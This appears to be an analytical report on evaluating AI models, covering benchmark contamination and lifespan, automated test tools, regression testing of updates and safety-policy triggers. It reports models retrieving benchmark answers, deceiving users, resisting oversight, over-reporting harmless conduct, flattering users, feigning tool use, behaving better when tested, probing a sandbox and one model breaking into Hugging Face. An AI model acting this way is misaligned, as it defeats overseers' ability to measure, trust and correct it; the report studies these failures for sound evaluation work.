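Some models also looked up the answers during the test. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying fixes from the projects' saved histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked access to the histories and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from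 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved answers for about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answers.

It seems normal for a large share of a test suite to be faulty. Epoch's June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems. When METR revised its 170 original tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total. The main reasons were confusing instructions, incorrect scoring and tasks where an agent could easily get the points without doing the work. A team planning a new suite will probably need to repair or discard a similar share.

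| Test | In use from | Trouble | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stops reporting scores in February 2026 because of leaks and faults | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | February 2026, when OpenAI recommends it | OpenAI withdraws its recommendation by early July 2026 because of faults | Under 5 months |
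| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | METR warns in May 2026 that results above 16 hours are unreliable | Just over 3 months |

Keeping the questions private slows the leaks. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that mark a file so developers can filter it out of training data. But a tester who runs a private question on an outside company's model has to send it to that company's computers. For open-source models, METR uses only providers that promise not to keep the data.

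### How long would a new suite last?

Suppose a team decides to build a replacement suite. The numbers below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

- The longest tasks in the new suite take a skilled person 16 hours.
- The best models manage 4-hour tasks when building starts.
- Building takes six months.
- The length of task that models can manage doubles at a steady rate.
- The suite is useful until models manage its longest tasks.

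Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings. In general, if T is the longest task, H is what models manage at the start, D is the doubling time and B is the building time:

useful life left at completion = D × log₂(T / H) − B

If the doubling time is four months, models reach 16 hours after eight months. Building the suite takes six of those months, which leaves two months to use it. If the doubling time is seven months, there are eight months to use it.

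Both rates are realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With its enlarged suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Progress may have sped up again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes a November 2026 METR report about Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. The report measures progress on Epoch's capabilities index, so the result may not apply to time horizons. If it did, a four-month doubling time would become two months.

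The last column of the table shows how long the hardest tasks would have to be for the suite to last a year after completion.

| Doubling time | Useful life left at completion | Longest task needed for a year of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 8 months | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 2 months | 91 hours |
| 89 days | None | About 285 hours |
| 2 months | None (out of date two months before completion) | 2,048 hours |

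2,048 hours is about a year of full-time work. Making tasks longer is an inefficient way to gain time, because each doubling of the longest task adds only one doubling time to the suite's life. Longer tasks also usually take longer to build, and each month saved on building gives the suite another full month of use.

The suite probably stops being useful sooner than assumed. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very imprecise, even though the model had not reached the top of the scale.

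Steady doubling is also a simplification. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those which take 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The example's range of 4 to 16 hours is well above the 2-to-30-minute range, but a doubling time calculated from the years when models were crossing that easier range may be too short for the years that follow.

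### How long METR's replacement took

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that METR was already building longer tasks in the autumn of 2025 because the best models could complete many of the old ones. The January enlargement of the suite helped only briefly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

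So at least a year passed between the start of the work and the new results. These dates don't show how much staff time went into the tasks, and a larger team might have been faster. Still, if a test suite takes a year to build and the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, the suite needs tasks eight times as long as today's models can manage to avoid being out of date on its first day.

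Just over six months passed between METR's warning in May and the update in November. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, among others.

A new suite also disrupts comparisons with older models. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A team that expects to replace its suite should run the new tasks on old models while those models are still available.

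### What harder tasks cost

Human baselines cost more for longer tasks. METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in its suite, from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from 6 to 5. It relied on estimates for the other 26.

As a rough illustration, at $150 an hour, the wage METR assumed in a separate study of research costs, one successful attempt at a 16-hour task costs $2,400. Three attempts at each of 31 such tasks cost about $223,000, before any payment to people who try and fail. One attempt at a 91-hour task costs $13,650 and takes more than two working weeks.

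Computing costs rise too. In that separate study, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and allowed up to $10,000 per run for computing and other operating costs, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR usually does six runs per task to estimate a time horizon, so testing one model on one task could cost up to $60,000. AISI has released a tool called optstop that reduces this kind of expense. It stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is still high.

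Staff time is harder to cut. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon evaluation should take about a day. In practice, the evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

Some test material is expensive to buy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

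A benchmark with 20 of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million for the flaws alone. It could also go out of date suddenly. If the software's maker finds and repairs a flaw, or someone publishes it, the task based on it no longer measures whether a model can discover an unknown flaw.

Tasks that a computer can grade are cheap to run, but models improve fastest on them because developers can train models on problems with automatically checkable answers. Open-ended tasks may stay difficult for longer, and METR's November update has more of them. But people have to judge the results, so each round of testing takes more human time.

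### Tests that AI systems write and run

Using AI models to write and run the tests can save much of this time. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. It works as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. The model might work for a company, for example, and come across evidence of fraud.
2. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and makes up the emails, files and tool results that the tested model sees. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach.
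3. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for dozens of qualities, such as deception or willingness to help with misuse.
4. The researcher reads the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic's first trial used 111 of these descriptions on 14 models. Some models deceived users, resisted oversight or helped with harmful requests. Some also tried to report their employer to outsiders for plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets. They may have been reacting more to how the story was told than to any harm in it.

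Petri is for exploring many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often and how strongly one chosen behaviour occurs. A researcher describes the behaviour and can supply examples. One AI model works out what to look for, and another writes scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour. Bloom then runs the scenarios as conversations, simulating the users and tools, and a judge scores them.

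Anthropic used Bloom to build tests for four behaviours, including sabotage over a long task and a model's bias towards itself. It ran 100 scenarios for each behaviour on 16 models and repeated the process three times. Building and refining these tests took a few days, compared with the six months in the worked example.

Anthropic checked whether Bloom could detect real differences by comparing an ordinary model with models instructed to show one of ten unusual behaviours. Bloom told them apart for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, the ordinary model turned out to show the behaviour about as often as the instructed one.

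Anthropic also compared the AI judges' scores with those staff had given by hand to 40 conversations. The rank correlation with the staff scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 means both put the conversations in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

METR's November update was less encouraging. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider a single one useful, Newsroom America reported. This is compatible with Bloom's success, because a person had already decided what Bloom should measure. Models seem much better at producing a hundred versions of a test than at working out which test someone needs.

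### Tests from real conversations

Developers can also build tests from users' past conversations. In the version OpenAI described in December 2025, it takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the new replies for problems such as deception. Nobody has to invent scenarios, and users constantly supply new conversations.

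The method revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information. Few people would have thought to test for this failure. OpenAI traced it to a fault in training that rewarded superficial use of the tool.

The GPT-6 Astra system card applies a similar idea to agents by simulating internal coding traffic. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change what happens next. If the old agent opened one file and the new agent opens another, the recording doesn't show what the new agent should see, so something has to simulate the rest.

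Past conversations also can't cover a tool that users haven't had yet, and they contain few examples of rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a case. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 30,000 conversations. This is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but much less so for an outside tester with no access to those users' conversations.

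### Are fast tests valid tests?

A hundred scenarios may contain much less information than they appear to. If one AI model writes all of them from the same description, many will probably have similar plots, and a model that behaves well in one will tend to behave well in the others. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of scenarios and r is the correlation between their results. With 100 scenarios and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 9. Generating another 900 from the same description would raise it only to just under 10. A few new descriptions written by different people would probably help more.

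AI judges can also be wrong in ways a good rank correlation doesn't show. A judge that scores every conversation two points too low would still rank them correctly and get a perfect correlation of 1, but it could put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold. In another task from METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether an agent misled its user may sometimes be more like scoring those arguments than like checking a sum.

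Tests can also be unrealistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes this criticism of METR's tasks, based partly on differences from real work that METR itself had listed. A computer can score all of the tasks, none involves working with other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few punish mistakes.

Figures from inside companies suggest that benchmark results may not reflect how well AI does real research. In March 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October, agents at the company succeeded on only 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark time horizons dramatically overstate what AI can do in real research.

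Part of the gap may come from how the hours are counted. METR describes its 2-hour tasks as work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Some of the gap may also come from comparing models from two companies. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a 16-hour horizon as the ability to take over two days of a researcher's work.

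For a safety decision, overestimating a model's ability is usually less dangerous than underestimating it. But an unrealistic test of a model's tendencies can make the model look safer than it is, because of evaluation awareness, meaning the model detects that it is being tested. METR says that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) uses an experiment with OpenAI's o3 to estimate how thoughts about being tested affect a model's behavior. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions. Removing its thoughts about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts.

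The larger of these effects is almost a doubling. If awareness had hidden the same share of bad behaviour in Anthropic's sandbox test, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 5.7% instead of 3.1%, still far below the 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the effect in o3 may be a poor guide to Mythos 5.2, which is a much newer model.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to detect awareness of being tested. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of this awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. Apollo wants outside testers to be able to suppress these signals too. It sells such testing and would benefit from better access, but the o3 experiment shows why a tester might need it, since nobody can edit a model's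 reasoning through an ordinary customer account.

A more realistic environment might prevent the suspicion, but METR isn't sure that sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

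Tests built from real conversations contain no invented details that might reveal to the model that it is being tested. This advantage is smaller when testing agents, because the files and tool results have to be simulated. Removing every clue from a simulation takes the slow, careful work that automated testing was supposed to avoid.

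## How is a new version checked against the last one?

An update replaces a version that people already rely on, so its developer needs to know what got worse as well as what got better. Programmers use regression tests to find what got worse. They keep a set of inputs with known correct outputs and rerun them all after every change to the program. If a tax calculator gets a sum right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, a change made in between broke it. Programmers usually also add a test for each bug they fix, so they will notice if it returns.

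### Why language models need a different kind of regression test

In ordinary software, a single failed test usually points to a bug. A single wrong answer from a language model may mean very little, because the same model can answer the same question differently a minute later. A model gives every possible next token a score and then picks one partly at random:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

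Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When T is close to zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Even then the answers aren't fully repeatable, because the scores fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and both the mix of requests and the hardware affect the scores slightly.

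*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measured how much GPT-3.5's answers vary between runs by giving each version the same opinion survey twice. Between runs, 2.8% of answers changed with the March 2023 version and 7.0% with the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, so most of that difference came from the update.

Many different answers can be correct, so a tester can't just compare the new text with the old. The choice of grader can decide whether an update looks good or bad. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and told it to return only code. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the June score was 70%. The 10% still matters to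 a customer whose software runs the code exactly as the model returns it.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect the comparison. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. On one set of 1,000 comments, an update to GPT-3.5 lowered the accuracy of the simplest prompt from 76.7% to 67.1% but raised that of a prompt with two worked examples from 73.3% to 77.4%. A developer who tests with only one prompt may therefore reach the wrong conclusion for customers who use another.

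### The steps of a comparison

A comparison that allows for all this has six steps:

1. Freeze the test suite. The team fixes the items, prompts and grader before it sees any results. The items can include old bugs, dangerous requests and past conversations, much as self-driving car companies replay recorded driving scenarios.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same items with the same settings. A score for the old version from months ago may come from a different grader or harness.
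3. Repeat each item several times. If the old version gets an item right 90% of the time and the new one 50%, a single run of each will still show two passes 45% of the time.
4. Compare the results with limits that the team wrote down beforehand, both for the whole suite and for each slice, meaning a group of similar items.
5. Give the new version to a small share of users, such as 1%, while everyone else keeps the old one.
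6. Widen the release if the trial goes well, or roll back to the old version if it doesn't. This works only if the old version is still running.

Ma and colleagues recommend limits for slices because single answers change too often and an overall average hides too much. But a team that checks many slices will get false alarms. If each of 20 independent slices has a 5% chance of failing by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team can require stronger evidence before failing a slice, or retest a failed slice on new items before blocking the release.

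### An update that fixes 40 items and breaks 30

Suppose the suite has 1,000 items. The old version passes 900 and the new one passes 910:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 60 |

The average rose from 90% to 91%. But the new version fails 30 items that the old one passed, which is 3% of the suite and 3.3% of the old version's passes.

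McNemar's test checks whether the net gain could be luck. It ignores the 930 items that didn't change and asks whether the other 70 split more unevenly than chance would explain:

χ² = (40 − 30)² / (40 + 30) ≈ 1.43

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Seventy tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time, so the team can't tell this update from one that makes no difference on average. With 70 changed items, the update would have needed to fix at least 44 and break at most 26 to reach significance.

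The 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from about −0.6 to +2.6 points. If the team's rule allowed a drop of at most one point overall, the update passes. For an 80% chance of confirming a true one-point gain, the team would need about 5,500 items, assuming the same share of items changed result between versions.

The 30 broken items may still not be luck. Suppose 12 of them are among 60 questions about drug doses, and the update fixed none of the 60. The score for doses has fallen by 20 points while the overall score has risen. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, all 12 changes would go the same way about once in 2,000 times. That figure holds only if the team decided to check drug doses separately before seeing the results, because someone who searches through hundreds of possible categories afterwards will almost always find one that looks bad.

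### Faults that occur once in 100,000 conversations

A perfect score on a rare danger is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a version completes n independent trials without a failure. The highest failure rate p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 1 in 333. To show with the same confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations, it needs 300,000 conversations without the fault. The trials also have to be independent, so variations on one scenario provide much less evidence than the same number of separate scenarios.

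A test suite of 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000, but the fault would affect about 100 conversations a day on a service that handles 10 million.

A small-traffic trial can help here because it supplies many conversations. On the same service, a trial with 1% of traffic produces 100,000 a day, or 300,000 in three days. If monitoring detects the fault in only half of the cases where it occurs, the developer needs six days instead of three.

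If the old version already had the fault, the developer must check whether it has become more common. In a million conversations, the developer would expect about 10 cases at the old rate and 20 if the rate had doubled, a difference that is usually large enough to notice. Collecting a million conversations takes ten days of the trial, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only seven days after GPT-6 Sol. A larger trial would be faster but would expose more people to the fault.

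A trial also measures only what the developer watches for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. The update had looked good in a small trial because the users in it seemed to like the model.

### The 2023 studies of ChatGPT

Ma and colleagues took five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 and treated each pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons across pairs, prompts and two sets of comments. Of all individual answers, 10.9% went from right to wrong. When an update improved overall accuracy, 87.9% of the time the newer model still got at least one answer wrong that the older model had got right.

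In a set of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, only 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions (cases that the old version got right and the new version got wrong). A moderator using the new version would have missed more abuse.

Some of these updates took effect without any change on the customer's side. OpenAI had replaced the model behind the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" twice by November 2023, and software that used this name got the new model each time.

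The study by Chen and colleagues got much more attention. In its first results, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March 2023 and only 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in this test was prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering yes. They tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that both versions usually guessed instead of doing the calculation. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They also objected that the researchers had checked whether the code ran but not whether it was correct. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence that it had become less capable.

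Chen and colleagues later revised the study, adding 500 numbers that weren't prime. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the later one. The critics, who had found both versions equally bad, had left out numbers with small factors, while the revised study included easy ones such as 16,450, which is even. The results may differ because the March version was better at the easy cases.

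A regression test needs items with different correct answers, so that a change in how the model guesses isn't mistaken for a change in skill. The critics accepted that a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability, because a customer's software may stop working either way.

Although some results got worse, GPT-4 became better at resisting a well-known trick for getting around its safeguards. When tested with this trick, it answered 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

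### Newer measurements

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, each new model failed 10 to 17 tasks that the old one had solved. The old models had each solved at most 125 of the tasks compared, so each new model failed at least 8% of the tasks its predecessor had solved.

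The researchers also tried to predict which answers would break. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence predicted this well if they knew that the old model had been right. Given one broken and one unbroken answer chosen at random, they could tell which was which 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, they could do so 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No single measure worked best for all tasks and updates.

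A developer could use such predictions to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Sheng and Lu highlight three cases, only one of which produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In general, the old model corrects some of the answers that the update broke but also gets some wrong that the new model would have got right.

Both versions answered each question only once in that study. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher overall, but it did better on 306 questions and worse on 254. If improvements and declines were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (McNemar's test), so the net gain is probably real.

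Cacioli counted a question as changed if the two versions differed by as few as two answers out of ten, which luck can easily produce on a borderline question. But 84% of the changed questions moved by at least four answers out of ten, so most of the movement was probably real. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels at random to see how many losses chance would produce, and the actual number was no higher. That check is better at showing whether gains outnumber losses than whether the losses are real, because a changed question still counts as changed after its labels are swapped.

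Cacioli compared the ten-run results for the Llama family with a single run of each version. A quarter of the changes found with single runs disappeared over ten runs, and 42% of the changes found with ten runs did not show up in the single runs.

An update to the software around a model can also break answers. Many products search a set of documents and give the model what they find. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaces an older keyword search with three newer methods and looks at questions where the new search no longer found a relevant passage. Between 15% and 21% of the answers to these questions went from right to wrong, compared with 1% to 7% in control groups.

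Sheng and Lu, and separately Cacioli, tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. With a stronger model, fewer answers that were right before might become wrong. Still, the studies show that a higher average score is no evidence that few answers have become wrong.

### Changes that nobody announces

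A customer can run a regression test only if they know that something has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible hidden changes, including further training, edited system prompts and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money.

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to look for such changes. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to a model and asked for a single token. They recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens and compared their averages over 24 requests with those over the previous 24. At GPT-4.1's prices, this method costs about $0.14 a year. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing samples of full answers, which would cost $146.

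Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. None affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI.

The real number of changes could be higher or lower. None of the providers that replied confirmed a particular change, although one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it could miss a change that affects only the length of answers. It also needs the probabilities, which only 23% of endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided. A customer can use the method as an alarm and run the full regression suite when it detects a change.

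A fault in the provider's equipment can have the same effect as an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a report in which Anthropic described three such bugs in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

### How customers test an update

A company that builds on someone else's model cares more about its own product than about general benchmarks. Chishti and colleagues suggest that it write a contract for the model's behaviour, group its tests by risk, and refuse an update that breaks the contract. For a coding assistant, the contract might require that more than 95% of database code passes its tests, that all structured data has the correct format, and that the security tests find no violations.

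The last requirement is demanding. By the rule of three, the company needs 300 independent runs without a violation to be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than 1% of cases. In their pilot, the researchers gave several Claude models 25 prompts and ran each prompt three to five times. Even 125 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.4%, and repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent.

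The pilot found useful problems, mostly with the format of structured data. The researchers also saw Claude Sonnet 4 pass all the tests on a database task one day and fail one the next, and they suspected a hidden change. This could easily be chance, because a model that fails a test 20% of the time has a 41% chance of passing it four times in a row.

A team that finds a regression often still has to fix it. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (Ueno, Kogo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at IBM Japan does this. The team checks that the application can call the new model, reruns the saved test cases and then rewrites the prompts until the answers are acceptable again. They expect the rewriting to take as much work as it did for the original product, and they say the amount is hard to predict. They also had a model write the prompts, but the results weren't much better than what people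 had written.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats instability under change as a separate risk for regulated products such as clinical research software. A product that passed its tests can get worse after an update to the model, the prompts or the documents it searches, even if the rest of the code is unchanged. The company responsible for the product may then have to assess it again and in some cases notify a regulator.

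### Fixed versions and retirement dates

Customers can avoid most surprises by choosing a fixed version, usually one with a date in its name, instead of a name such as "chat-latest". They can then test a newer version while the old one keeps running, and switch when they are ready.

But a fixed version won't always be available. OpenAI classes each model as active, deprecated (still available, but with an announced retirement) or shut down, and notifies affected customers by email. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records a notice on 2 June 2026 that three image models would shut down on 1 December, six months later. In April 2026 OpenAI announced the retirement of a group of older models, and the email reproduced in *Deprecation notice* gives the first shutdown date as 23 July, only about three months later.

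Three months may be enough to test one replacement, but OpenAI will release several newer candidates in that time if it keeps up its autumn pace. Its recommendation can also change. In its June notice, OpenAI recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for gpt-image-1-mini, but it now recommends two versions of gpt-image-2.6 in its list of upcoming shutdowns. A customer who tested gpt-image-2 in the summer has to decide whether to test again. It is usually sensible to finish testing one candidate, even if a better one comes out in the meantime.

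Customers who have trained their own variant of an OpenAI model can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, although their current variants will work until OpenAI retires the underlying model. They will then have to rely on prompts or change provider, because they can't rebuild the variant on a newer OpenAI model.

Once the old version is retired, nobody can use it for paired testing on new items or as a fallback. A customer should therefore save several of its answers to every test item before the shutdown date, along with the prompts and settings that produced them.

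### What a frozen suite can't find

Like any test built in advance, a regression suite covers only the problems somebody thought of. Chishti and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand around failures they expected, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee coverage. Testers of ordinary software can measure which lines of a program their tests have run, but nobody has a comparable measure for everything people might ask a language model.

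New abilities are especially easy to miss because the old suite has no tasks for them. The team can prepare for some by including tasks that the old version always fails. If the worked example were a set of hacking tasks, its 40 "fixed" items would be the worrying ones, because each would be an attack that the model couldn't carry out before. But these tasks reveal only the abilities they test, so a capability assessment still has to look for others.

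The suite can also miss a slow decline. If the team allows each update to be up to one point worse than the last, the model could be ten points worse after ten updates even though every comparison passed. To prevent this, the team can also compare each new version with a fixed older one for as long as the older one is available.

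## Which updates have to be tested afresh?

A developer can rerun a regression suite on every update, but a full assessment takes too long for that. Suppose a company ships one change a week and a full assessment takes one team three weeks. To assess every change, the company would need three teams working all year, and it would wait three weeks for each result. So developers run quick tests on most updates and reserve the full assessment for those that look important.

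Suppose the company makes 50 changes a year and two of them introduce a serious danger. Its quick test catches 95% of dangerous changes and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones. The company will do about seven full assessments a year instead of 50 (0.95 × 2 + 0.10 × 48 = 6.7), with a roughly 10% chance of missing at least one danger. But this works only if all 50 changes go through the quick test. If someone exempts a dangerous change because it looks minor, neither test will catch it.

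According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI underestimated what one of its unreleased models could do, so it wasn't monitoring the model when it broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

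### What can trigger a new assessment

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations as a feature that developers' policies share. The policies differ in what triggers a new assessment, which can be more computing power, the passage of time, a measured gain in ability or a new use.

Computing power is easy to plan around, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Policies usually count effective compute, which multiplies raw computing power by gains in efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a trigger set at a factor k goes off after:

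months = 12 × log(k) / log(g)

With ninefold growth a year, a fourfold trigger goes off after about 7.6 months. If progress is twice as fast (81-fold growth a year), it goes off after 3.8 months.

This trigger misses gains that need little or no training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the company's faster releases to advances in reasoning, which can produce new capabilities with less training than before. The sevenfold gain in time horizon that AISI reported on cyber tasks came entirely from letting models use more tokens.

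A time trigger is even easier to schedule. It also catches small changes that add up, including better prompts and tools that outsiders invent. But it can miss updates released between test dates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart, so a six-month schedule could have missed both.

A measured gain in ability is a trigger closer to what people worry about, but it gives testers almost no notice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes test results from the previous few days. The company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. A team that started building its deeper cyber tests then would have been months late. This trigger also needs a quick test that isn't saturated, or a gain won't show up in the score.

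An unchanged model can become more dangerous when the developer adds a feature, such as giving it a web browser or letting customers fine-tune it. The developer decides when to add such features and can prepare tests for them. It has much less control over what customers connect to the model afterwards.

### Anthropic's policy, from fixed triggers to periodic reports

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous.

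The company had trouble complying with this. In the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company's methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence anyway. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", and it kept the fourfold trigger.

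In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

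Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, on 24 February. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if others don't.

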